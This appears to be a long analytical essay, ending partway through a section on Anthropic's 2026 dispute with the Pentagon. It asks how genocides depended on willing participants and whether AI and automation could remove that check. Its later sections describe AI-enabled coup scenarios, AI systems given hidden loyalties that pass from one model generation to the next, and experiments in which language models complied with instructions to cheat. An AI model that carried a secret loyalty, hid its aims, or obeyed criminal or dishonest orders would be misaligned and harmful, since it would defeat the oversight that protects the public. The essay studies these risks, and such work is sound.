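In *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961), the historian Raul Hilberg describes the Holocaust as an administrative process. Officials first decided who counted as a Jew, then took the victims' property, forced the victims into ghettos and killed them. Each step made the next easier, because a family that officials had registered, impoverished and moved into a guarded district was easy to find and had no money to flee. Hilberg stresses that the work was divided among ministries, the army, private firms and the Nazi party, which largely used people who already had similar jobs.

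The railway billed the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the killing, for one-way third-class tickets at a group rate, with children under ten at half price. The historian Christopher Browning writes in *Ordinary Men*, an extract in The Montreal Review from his book of that name, that officials could schedule trains or compile lists without confronting the murders. Many must have noticed that full trains kept going to small Polish villages and coming back empty. But they didn't have to hurt anyone in person, and each could tell himself that the trains would run without him.

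The biomathematician Lewi Stone used railway records in *Quantifying the Holocaust* (2019) to estimate how fast the Nazis killed people during Operation Reinhard. They murdered some 1.7 million Jews from German-occupied Poland in this operation, most of them at the death camps Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. Stone's main data covered 480 deportations from 393 towns and ghettos, according to Jewish News' *Study reveals the Nazis murdered 1.47 million Jews in 100 days*.

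The killing in the Holocaust was much more concentrated in time than yearly totals suggest. Stone estimates in *Quantifying the Holocaust* that the Nazis murdered more than 1.47 million Jews in 100 days in 1942, about 14,700 a day and over a quarter of all the Jews they killed during the war. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reports that the speed probably confused the victims and made it harder for them to organise resistance. Stone writes in The Conversation that the surge followed an order from Hitler in late July to speed up the killing, and ended because hardly any Jews were left in the area. The Nazis still had trains and staff available when it ended.

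About 400 people ran the three camps where most of the victims of Operation Reinhard died. Each camp had roughly 20 to 35 German staff and about 100 guards, many of them former Soviet prisoners of war. They forced Jewish prisoners to do much of the labour. But they also depended on the police who emptied the ghettos, the railway workers who moved the trains and the clerks who had drawn up the lists.

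The number of people who took part in the Holocaust as a whole was far higher. In *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996), the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen estimates that more than 100,000 Germans, and probably far more, took part in the extermination. He adds that German investigators have catalogued over 333,000 people, not all of them German, who served in camps, ghettos, execution squads and other institutions that killed Jews and others. Gas chambers meant that fewer people had to kill face to face, but a large workforce still had to bring victims to the chambers.

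### How many Rwandans took part

Rwanda's genocide began on 6 April 1994, after the assassination of the country's president. Hutu extremists in the government set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority, and about 100 days of killing left at least 500,000 people dead. Estimates of how many people took part have ranged from tens of thousands to three million, which would mean every Hutu adult in the country.

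Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, sought a better estimate by interviewing 210 convicted prisoners who had pleaded guilty, in 15 prisons. Because they had reason to play down their own crimes, he also asked how large their attacking groups had been and how many neighbourhoods the members came from.

On average, each neighbourhood had supplied 22 attackers. Straus estimated that the genocide took place in 5,852 neighbourhoods, which gives 128,744 people. Different people joined in on different days, so he raised the average to between 30 and 35. He then added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen and subtracted a small number for areas with few Tutsi or an early rebel victory. His final estimate is 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14 to 17 per cent of adult Hutu men. He acknowledges that some of these adjustments are informed guesses, but his estimate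 is much better supported than the ones it replaced.

Straus counts anyone who joined an attack as a perpetrator, including people who didn't kill. The prisoners admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. If 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate, they would account for 126,000 of 500,000 deaths, or about a quarter. The other 20,000 perpetrators, who were soldiers, militiamen and especially zealous civilians, would have killed nearly 19 people each. This split depends on the prisoners' honesty. If the true average were 1.4, the ordinary participants would be responsible for half of the deaths.

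Human Rights Watch also found that the number of people each attacker killed varied widely. Some soldiers with machine guns or grenade launchers may each have killed dozens or hundreds of people, while elsewhere a group with clubs and sharpened bamboo killed a single person. Only one of the prisoners in Straus's sample said he had attacked alone.

A Rwandan government study, which Straus could not verify, attributes 38 per cent of the deaths to machetes, 17 per cent to clubs and only 15 per cent to firearms. The organisers also had identity cards that stated each person's ethnic group, radio stations that broadcast incitement, and state officials in every neighbourhood. These served some of the purposes that registration had served in Europe.

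Stone puts the killing rate in Rwanda at 8,000 a day. With Straus's lower death toll, it would be about 5,000. In Geggel's *1.32 Million Jews Were Killed in Just Three Months During the Holocaust*, Browning cautions that the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide are hard to compare, because Rwanda's average rate was higher than the Holocaust's over its four main years, but its peak was lower than the Holocaust peak Stone studied. Even at that peak, the German system killed only about two to three times as fast as Rwanda's killers did on average. The organisers in Rwanda made up for simple weapons by using large numbers of people.

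### Was a small group enough?

Valentino thinks that leaders choose mass killing as a strategy to reach political or military goals, and that ethnic hatred explains much less of it than people usually assume. If he is right, a small committed group can carry out a mass killing as long as the public stays passive.

A small group may have done most of the killing in Rwanda, although Straus estimates that 200,000 people took part. If 20,000 of them did most of it, they were under 1 per cent of the adult Hutu population. More than four in five adult Hutu men joined no attack, but the genocide went on until a rebel army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, won the war.

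Many of those who didn't attack anyone still joined patrols that the state had ordered or looted the victims' homes, so "passive" doesn't describe them well. Others had good reason to be afraid, since the attackers also killed Hutu who refused to take part.

A local official could do more to stop the killing than a neighbour who stayed at home. Straus found one commune under government control, Giti, where genocide did not occur. Its mayor opposed the violence, and the rebels soon arrived. If they had come later, the government might have replaced him, as it replaced other local leaders who resisted.

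Valentino concludes that efforts to prevent mass killing should focus on disarming the leaders and small groups who organise it and removing them from power. This follows from his thesis that such campaigns need little public support, and so can continue despite widespread public reluctance. His conclusion would also apply to a small group that used AI to seize control of a country.

### The men of Police Battalion 101

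Browning's *Ordinary Men* describes a commander who let his men refuse to kill. The members of Reserve Police Battalion 101 were mostly middle-aged, working-class men from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the small Polish town of Józefów. He wept over the order and said that anyone who did not feel up to the task could be excused.

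One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp took the man under his protection, and another ten or twelve then handed in their rifles, according to LitCharts' *Ordinary Men*. In all, about a dozen of the 500 men (some 2 to 3 per cent) accepted the offer, and the battalion killed around 1,500 people that day, according to Publishers Weekly's *Ordinary Men*.

Others dropped out after the shooting began. One policeman later testified that he had deliberately missed his fourth victim, run into the woods and vomited. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the men refused or evaded the shooting. In Mir, a town in Belarus, a Jewish survivor who worked undercover as a police interpreter saw three of 13 German policemen stay away from every operation against Jews. Browning's estimate is slightly below the 22 per cent of missile crews who fail to launch in *WarGames*, but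 the policemen, unlike missile crews, had to look at their victims.

Trapp's offer remained in force, so anyone could have dropped out later, Browning explains in Psychiatry Podcast's *Ordinary Men Transcript*. Yet in 16 months the battalion shot 38,000 people and sent another 45,000 to Treblinka. Even if a fifth of the men would not shoot, 400 were still available to do so.

Goldhagen and Browning agree that many ordinary Germans took part in the killing, largely of their own free will, but they disagree about why. Goldhagen argues that the men wanted to kill Jews because German culture had taught Germans for generations that Jews were evil and dangerous. He says Germany never executed, jailed or seriously punished a German for refusing to kill Jews, and that so many men in Battalion 101 volunteered for execution squads that some had to be left behind.

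In the last month of the war, an adjutant of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered the guards on a death march from Helmbrechts to stop killing Jews. The guards disobeyed, so obedience doesn't explain the killings that followed. By Goldhagen's figures, the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women on the three-week march and none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish prisoners.

Browning replies that antisemitism was important but not sufficient. Battalion 101 included 14 young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in the German culture that Goldhagen describes. A German witness said they were present at every operation their company carried out. In a Polish village, men from the battalion shot 12 to 15 elderly Poles in reprisal for an attack on a German policeman, and then went back to the cinema. Browning thinks that conformity, loyalty to comrades and the pressures of war and dictatorship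 also led reluctant men to kill.

The evidence about the Luxembourgers is thin, since it rests on one witness and on the silence of others. Browning's explanation still seems better, because it can include the hatred that Goldhagen documents, while Goldhagen's single cause does not easily explain the men who went into the woods to be sick or the killing of Poles. Browning also points out that Goldhagen excluded self-exonerating testimony unless other evidence supported it, which removed much of the evidence of reluctance before his analysis began.

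If Goldhagen is right, an organiser can recruit mass killers only among people who have long hated the victims, and would struggle to turn them against other groups. If Browning is right, the organiser mainly needs an authority that the men accept and comrades they don't want to let down. Neither explanation covers a campaign to kill everyone, in which the recruits' own families would be among the victims.

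Germany let men ask to be excused from shooting, but Browning notes that courts martial tried those who encouraged others not to shoot. A commander could replace one man more easily than a company whose members had persuaded one another to refuse. One policeman said he had not accepted Trapp's offer partly because the Jews would not have escaped even if he had. He was probably right about the effect of refusing alone, and hundreds of others could have given the same reason.

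### What Milgram's volunteers did

The psychologist Stanley Milgram began his experiments at Yale University in 1961, partly to find out whether ordinary Americans would obey orders to hurt someone. He told his volunteers that he was studying memory. Each had to read word pairs to a man in another room and punish every wrong answer with an electric shock, using 30 switches labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know this. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases in turn, starting with a request to continue and ending with a statement that the volunteer had no other choice.

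In the version of the experiment Milgram published in 1963, the man pretending to receive shocks pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon afterwards stopped answering. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 continued to 450 volts, the well-known 65 per cent.

Milgram also ran many variations, and the results differed too much for 65 per cent to be a fixed measure of human obedience. About a fifth of the volunteers went to the end when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, and only a tenth did when two actors posing as volunteers refused to go on. But 37 out of 40 went to the end when somebody else pressed the switch and they had only a supporting task, which resembles the railway clerk's job more than the policeman's.

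Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in a study published in 2009. To protect his volunteers, he stopped at 150 volts, where the man first demands to be released. In Milgram's comparable version, 79 per cent of those who passed this point had gone on to the end. Burger found that 70 per cent of his volunteers were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent of Milgram's, a difference that could be due to chance. His study suggests that people had not become much more defiant since Milgram's experiment, but it can't show how many would have gone to 450 volts.

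Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that the volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed they were helping science, not simply because they were obeying. Their evidence includes the four phrases, the last of which, that the volunteer has no choice, is the closest to an order. In Burger's study, everyone who heard it refused.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people heard the fourth phrase only after resisting the first three. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem in a 2014 experiment in which each volunteer heard only one type of phrase during a milder but still unpleasant task. People persisted longer when the experimenter said the study required it than when he told them they had no choice. If that result also applies to violence, a leader or an AI trying to get people to kill would have to give them a cause.

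In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed Milgram's own records and found that volunteers who believed the man was really in pain were more likely to stop, so 65 per cent may overstate how many people would knowingly hurt someone that badly. The experimenter had also assured the volunteers that the shocks would cause no permanent injury. Battalion 101 is a better guide to how many people refuse to kill. Milgram's variations are more useful for learning what makes refusal more likely, and they suggest that seeing someone else refuse makes a very large difference.

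### Refusals in 1962, 1983 and 1991

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine was carrying a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the exhausted captain thought war might already have started and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him. Other accounts differ from Orlov's, and historians dispute how close the captain came to firing and whether he needed Arkhipov's consent.

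Stanislav Petrov was on duty in September 1983 when the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. He expected a real attack to involve many more, and he judged the alarm to be false. He did not refuse an order, and he couldn't launch anything himself. His superiors therefore did not receive a warning he had endorsed, though they might have doubted it too.

Both men probably made nuclear war less likely. But Arkhipov questioned whether war had begun, and Petrov questioned whether any missiles were coming. Their decisions don't show that officers would refuse a genuine order to launch, or an order that was based on a false warning they believed.

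The refusals of August 1991 were much closer to mutiny. Soviet hardliners detained the country's president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and planned to storm the parliament building in Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance and thousands of civilians had gathered. Officers of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to carry out the assault, and several senior military commanders stalled. The plotters called off the attack, and their coup, during which three protesters died, collapsed the next day.

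The officers' accounts should be treated with some caution, because Yeltsin won and everyone involved had a reason to claim they had supported him. Still, the assault did not happen, and the hardliners could not find other troops in time. The commanders were in touch with one another, so each could see that he was not alone. They could also choose which authority to obey, since Yeltsin was the elected president of Russia and had declared the coup illegal. When Milgram had two experimenters give contradictory instructions, none of the 20 volunteers gave the maximum shock.

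### The general who said no in Beijing

Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, one of China's best units. On 18 May 1989, his superiors ordered him to send 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles to Beijing, where protesters had filled Tiananmen Square. Xu said he was unwilling to take part, objecting that this was a political matter and that good and bad people were mixed in the crowd. He warned that whoever carried out the order might become "a sinner of history", according to the trial transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025).

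But under pressure from his superiors, he also passed the order on by telephoning his army's political commissar, and he left it to others to decide who would command the troops. He told the court that the unit should carry out the order even though he personally did not want to.

Torigian (2026) writes in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* that Xu's fellow officers changed his mind the next day, and that he gave instructions on how to prepare. But the leadership had decided the night before to remove him, and the 38th Group Army set out without him. Crowds of residents kept it from reaching the city centre on 20 May, which delayed it more than Xu's refusal had. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* reports that soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, or by some estimates thousands, on 3 and 4 June.

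Xu was sentenced to five years in prison, which *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters* calls relatively lenient. His refusal was brave, and he was right about the bloodshed. It failed to prevent the killing because his superiors had other officers who could lead his troops and about two weeks to put them in charge.

Xu's refusal might have achieved more if other commanders had also refused. Torigian describes widespread opposition to the use of force. Seven retired generals signed a letter calling for a peaceful solution, and the Communist Party's general secretary would not enforce martial law. But Deng Xiaoping, the party's leader, had enough authority that most who disagreed with him still thought they had to accept his decision. The leadership also made an example of Xu, partly to stop him or anyone else from wavering at a more critical moment.

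### When one refusal is enough

Refusals are more likely to prevent a killing when every participant is essential. If each person asked to take part has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, a battalion of 500 loses about 100 men and can still carry out a massacre. But if a weapon will fire only when ten particular people, none of them replaceable, all cooperate, the same refusal rate leaves only about an 11 per cent chance that all ten will comply.

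Real refusals depend on one another. At Józefów, ten or twelve men stepped forward to refuse only after one man had done so and their commander had protected him. If refusals cluster, the ten people at the weapon might all comply more often than the calculation suggests, while the battalion might occasionally lose most of its men at once. The risk of refusal spreading may be why Nazi Germany punished people more harshly for speaking out than for quietly asking for other work.

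Refusal has therefore been a poor check on genocide and other long campaigns by a state against a minority, because organisers had time to replace people who refused and could give the reluctant ones easier jobs. It has been a better check on sudden attacks that depended on a few particular people or units, as in Moscow in 1991, though it helped there that the soldiers disagreed about who was entitled to give them orders. At Tiananmen the soldiers had only one government to obey, and enough of them fired for the crackdown to succeed.

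The famous cases probably make refusal look more effective than it is, because most refusals that changed nothing left no comparable record. Historians know what the non-shooters of Battalion 101 did largely because West German prosecutors questioned the battalion's members some 20 years later, and Xu's trial stayed secret until somebody leaked the video in 2025. But lists of mass killings can also make refusal look less effective, because they would omit any killing that an official prevented by quietly ignoring an order.

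A campaign to kill everyone would also need help from its intended victims. The nearest precedent is the Jewish prisoners the SS forced to work in the death camps. They saw what was happening to everyone else and had every reason to expect the same, but guards could shoot them at any moment, and many worked for months. Prisoners rose up at Treblinka in August 1943 and at Sobibor that October, when fewer trains were arriving and they feared the SS would soon kill them too. Several hundred escaped, and the SS closed Sobibor soon afterwards. By then the SS had murdered most of the Jews of occupied Poland.

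## Does automation remove the need for willing people?

An organiser with better machines than the SS had would need fewer workers. Some might only have to approve a machine's recommendations, and others might never learn what their work was for. If machines could do everything, the organiser would need nobody's consent, but full automation is a much stronger assumption than partial automation.

### Fewer people, fewer refusals

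Suppose a killing depends on 100 people, each of whom independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the killing will probably fail even though almost everyone is willing to take part. If automation reduces the number of people to ten, the chance that nobody refuses rises to about 90 per cent, even though each person is as likely to refuse as before.

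Each of the remaining ten would have to be almost 10 per cent likely to refuse for the killing to be as likely to fail as before. People who know that the killing depends on them might take the decision more seriously than they would as one of a hundred. But an organiser who has to fill only ten posts can vet the candidates more carefully.

The calculation assumes that people decide independently and that nobody can replace a person who refuses. If the organiser has one substitute for each of the 100 posts, and the substitutes are just as likely to refuse, a post stays empty only when both people refuse, which happens once in 10,000 times. The chance of filling every post is then 99 per cent. Having one substitute per post helps the organiser more than eliminating 90 of the posts. If all 100 people follow the same lead, so that either everyone complies or everyone refuses, the chance of success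 is also 99 per cent, even without substitutes.

Reducing the number of people needed matters most in a sudden attack, such as a nuclear launch, because the organiser has no time to replace anyone who refuses. In a long campaign against a minority, the main advantage of a smaller workforce is probably that fewer people can warn the victims or testify afterwards.

### Approving what a machine proposes

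The most detailed public accounts of people approving targets with the help of software come from Israel's war in Gaza, though the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes many of them. The IDF used decision-support systems there rather than relying on fully autonomous weapons, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. Two of these systems became well known. The IDF (2024) describes Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel") as a tool that suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to investigate, and Lavender as a database that connects information about members of armed groups.

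+972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* describes how Habsora increased the supply of targets, based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said that the army had sometimes produced only 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that Habsora produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, the army attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, roughly three times the daily rate of attacks in 2021. Intelligence officers said that in earlier wars the air force had run out of targets with any military value within weeks.

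People still worked on each target. The army's target centre had hundreds of staff. One of them told +972 Magazine that the staff followed a checklist and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. A former officer said a person looked at every target before an attack but did not have to spend much time on it.

Six intelligence officers interviewed for Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, alleged that the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The officers said the army knew the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

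One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, compared with about nine years at half an hour each. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and checking their sex would not have cleared any of the men. Such brief checks take little labour, but these figures can't be used to estimate deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

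The IDF rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it had no AI system that identified terrorists or predicted who was one, and that Lavender was not a list of people it could attack. It also denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a longer explanation updated in October 2026, it says that a human analyst must identify every target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander then decides whether to attack. It also says that neither tool may be the only basis for choosing a target.

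Fortune (2024) points out that the officers who described Lavender are anonymous and that it could not verify their accounts. Still, much of the disagreement may arise because the army describes its rules while the officers describe what they did during particular weeks. Analysts can break a rule requiring an independent examination if they are in a hurry and their commanders let them. The army also now says that Habsora only directs an analyst's attention, which fits poorly with its spokesperson's statement in November 2023 that Habsora used automatic tools to produce targets "at a fast pace". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

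If the officers are right, people had the authority to reject a name but lacked the time and information to do so sensibly. An organiser of mass killing could exploit this, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name sees very little that might make him want to refuse, even though he has thousands of chances to do so. The policemen of Battalion 101, by contrast, had to face their victims.

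### Was it automation bias?

Psychologists have shown that people can trust software too much even when they have nothing to gain from its mistakes. For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, these students missed it about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, most followed the recommendation even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

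In a later experiment, the researchers found that students made fewer such errors if they expected that they would have to justify their accuracy. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of its advice, while those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much. A short course on AI could therefore make officers more likely to over-rely on it.

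The mistakes in these experiments were honest, and nobody died from them. They explain how an officer might approve a strike on an innocent person without meaning to. They explain much less about Lavender, because the officers in Abraham's investigation say they knew about the errors. Accepting a known error rate to save time is a policy that somebody has to choose. People also decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable, though software may have calculated the number expected from each strike. Another source told +972 Magazine that commanders could authorise attacks on every target whose file predicted no more than five civilian deaths.

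Training against automation bias would help an army that wanted to find its mistakes, but it would do little to restrain commanders who had decided to tolerate those mistakes and nothing to restrain commanders who wanted to kill civilians.

### Not knowing what the work is for

People who work with automated systems can still know what harm they will cause. Sources told +972 Magazine that the target files in Gaza listed how many civilians an attack on a home was likely to kill. Anyone who read such a file knew more about what would happen to the victims than a German railway clerk did from a timetable.

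An organiser could use software to divide a mass killing into jobs that look innocent. One person might update a population register, another test navigation software, and a third charge batteries. In past mass killings, many of the officials who coordinated the work knew what they were organising. If an AI coordinated it instead, far fewer people might know.

The killers could most easily keep staff ignorant while preparing. Once people started dying in large numbers, the staff would hear about it, and some would work out what they had been helping with. In a campaign lasting months, the killers would then need another way to keep them working, such as fear, though they might not if the attack was over within a day.

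The people who give the orders can also avoid knowing too much. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments that paid volunteers according to the die rolls they reported, so that lying earned them a few more cents. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Honesty fell to about 75 per cent when a machine reported for them and they told it which number to give for each roll. It was about 50 per cent when they chose examples for the machine to learn from, and only about 15 per cent when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

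The volunteers who used the dial could cheat without telling the machine to lie. A commander who ordered software to make a district safe, without saying whom to kill, might find it just as easy to avoid thinking about the result. People who cheat for a few cents won't necessarily kill, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to behavior in war. The researchers also note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A prosecutor could still use a vague order against the commander.

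### An army that obeys one person

At the extreme, machines could replace the people whose consent a ruler needs. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. They focus on the seizure of power, but warn that such a coup could lead to atrocities, because the new ruler could afterwards replace even the allies who had helped.

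"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. The first is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce or force obeys one person or small group instead of the law or an institution. This could happen without an elaborate plot. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state insists that they obey him, and the designers train them to follow both him and the law without specifying which takes priority. When he gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

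An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution but actually serves someone else. A company's chief executive could replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to give the next generation of AI a hidden loyalty to him. Each generation could pass this loyalty to the next, until an army bought one of the systems. Forethought says researchers have already trained AI systems that hide their aims, although in April 2025 this deception was still basic and easy to find. Later versions might be harder to detect, particularly if only the company that built them had the skill to inspect them.

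The third danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They could use it to plan a coup, design weapons or take control of other people's military systems while everyone else relied on weaker models. They could also use it to build secret loyalties into military AI, so the three dangers can reinforce one another.

Military robots matter most in this argument because a coup currently requires soldiers to cooperate. Soldiers in established democracies rarely attempt one, since they are loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Good advice and clever propaganda might help a would-be ruler persuade soldiers, but he would still need their cooperation. If robots replaced soldiers, he would only have to give the order. He wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest did not intervene.

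All this depends on AI far more capable than anything available when Forethought published its report. Most of the routes the report describes also require armies to deploy fully autonomous robots widely. According to the report, competition between countries will push them to do so. Ukraine's wartime adoption of ground robots offers some support for this, though people there still maintain the robots, and drone makers expect people to keep deciding on strikes.

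### Who could still get in the way?

A robot army would still need technicians, but they would be less able to stop a coup than to stop a mass killing. A coup can be over in a few days, so robots that broke down after a week might already have put their owner in power. If the killing lasted 100 days, as in Rwanda, a robot serviced every 48 hours, like the one that held a position in Ukraine, would need about 50 visits from technicians, who could stop coming. The new ruler would try to pay or threaten them into complying, so stopping the killing would require enough of them to refuse at the same time.

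Suppliers could cut off parts, ammunition or software updates. This works better if the ruler has small stockpiles and the suppliers are abroad, beyond the reach of his police. Forethought replies that AI workers could eventually make strikes ineffective, but for that to happen, the ruler's industry would have to run without people too.

Rival forces may be the most serious obstacle at the start. The few battalions in Forethought's argument succeeded because others stayed out. Human units often stay out of a coup partly because they don't want to shoot fellow soldiers, and they might be more willing to shoot at robots. But no such reluctance would stop the robots from firing on them, and if commanders relied on the same AI for advice, it might tell them that resistance was pointless.

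Foreign armies can also stop mass killings, though mainly when they are stronger than the government responsible and willing to fight. Rebels ended the killings in Rwanda by force, but if one country had a large lead in military AI, its killings might be impossible to stop that way.

To preserve such obstacles, Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders pass through several officials or need approval from more than one. This works only if nobody can bypass those officials, and a president might do so by replacing them with loyal ones.

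### Could machines commit fewer atrocities than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues for replacing soldiers with robots in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Robots don't get frightened or angry, they don't want revenge for a dead friend, and they can take risks to confirm that someone is an enemy. They might also report crimes that soldiers would conceal. Arkin cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About 10 per cent admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

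He has a good point about crimes that soldiers commit against orders. The Helmbrechts guards ignored an order to stop killing, which obedient robots would have followed. But at Józefów, obedient robots would have shot everyone they were ordered to shoot.

Whether robots would reduce atrocities therefore depends on whether soldiers or their leaders cause them. An army whose leaders want to obey the law might kill fewer civilians with well-tested robots than with tired and frightened soldiers. If the leaders want a massacre, the same robots replace the soldiers who might have refused to carry it out. A buyer can't know which kind of leader will command the robots in 20 years.

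### How readily does AI comply?

A robot army would restrain its commander only if the AI controlling it sometimes refused orders. Köbis and colleagues tested refusal with dishonest instructions rather than violent ones. Volunteers wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls for them, and the researchers gave these instructions to people and to language models. The human agents earned a bonus for following them.

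Almost all the people and models followed honest instructions. When asked to cheat as much as possible, people complied 42 per cent of the time and GPT-4 93 per cent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a second task, the agents reported income on which the volunteers owed a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. People complied with requests to cheat fully less often in this task, at 26 per cent, as did GPT-4, at 61 per cent. The models may have associated the tax task more strongly with familiar rules.

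Adding a warning helped, and a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked better than a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair. Köbis and colleagues call this discouraging because nobody can write a separate prohibition for every possible misdeed. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models they tested, responded best to the warnings. The other three were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

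All four models are now old, and companies usually train models more thoroughly against helping with violence than against cheating on a die roll. The study therefore can't show how often a current model would refuse to help with a massacre, but it does show that an AI may lack the scruples of an average person. An army could also choose a model with fewer safeguards or train its own.

Even an AI that refused as often as people do might be a weaker check. Copies of the same model are likely to respond to the same order in much the same way. If each of 100 robots had a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of full compliance would be 37 per cent if they decided independently, but 99 per cent if they all decided alike. A commander could also test the model on simulated orders and change it if it refused. China's leaders had no such way to learn in advance that General Xu Qinxian would object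 to leading his troops into Beijing.

The similarity between copies could also protect people. If the designers got the model to refuse to kill civilians, the whole force would refuse together, which almost never happens in a human army. Whoever decides what the model refuses would therefore have enormous influence.

### AI that follows the law

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that, in high-stakes settings such as government, designers should build AI agents that are loyal but refuse to break core constitutional and criminal laws, even when the person they serve tells them to. They fear "AI henchmen" that would carry out any order, however criminal.

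Earlier lawyers often imagined translating a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because language models can already read and reason about laws written in ordinary language. They would also impose legal duties directly on AI agents, much as the law does on companies. They acknowledge their proposal leaves many important questions open.

The most troubling objection is that the law can support the killers. A Chinese court imprisoned Xu for disobeying the martial law order, so an AI that followed Chinese law as that court understood it would have obeyed. The proposal's focus on constitutional and criminal law helps where those laws protect people from their government. International law forbids genocide everywhere, and designers could include that prohibition, but a government planning genocide would probably leave it out.

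In a constitutional crisis, an AI would also have to decide whose law to follow, as Soviet soldiers did in Moscow in August 1991. Forethought raises this problem and adds that an AI may lack the information to judge whether an order is legal. If its commanders falsely tell it that the people in a building are enemy fighters, it could kill them while trying to obey the law. A human soldier could make the same mistake, but might hear children's voices or ask a neighbour.

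Armies also have reason to worry that an AI would refuse legal orders. Suppose that one order in 10,000 is illegal, and that an AI refuses 99 per cent of illegal orders but also 1 per cent of legal ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would wrongly refuse about 100 and rightly refuse about one. Few generals would accept that during a war. Limiting refusals to the gravest crimes would reduce the problem, because an order to shoot a crowd of prisoners is easier to recognise as illegal than an order for a slightly disproportionate air strike.

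These objections don't show that an army would be better off with AI that obeys every order. A would-be mass killer would still have to remove even an imperfect rule against attacking civilians, and doing so might alert people. Forethought argues that many leaders would seize power only if they found an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards could prevent some coups. That is plausible, but such safeguards are less likely to stop a leader who has already decided on a massacre and controls the programmers.

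### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Defense Department disagreed over who may limit what a military AI does. While negotiating a contract worth up to $200 million, Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being free to use technology it had bought for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

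On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label previously used only for foreign adversaries, and ordered military contractors to cut ties with it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. Anthropic sued in two courts.

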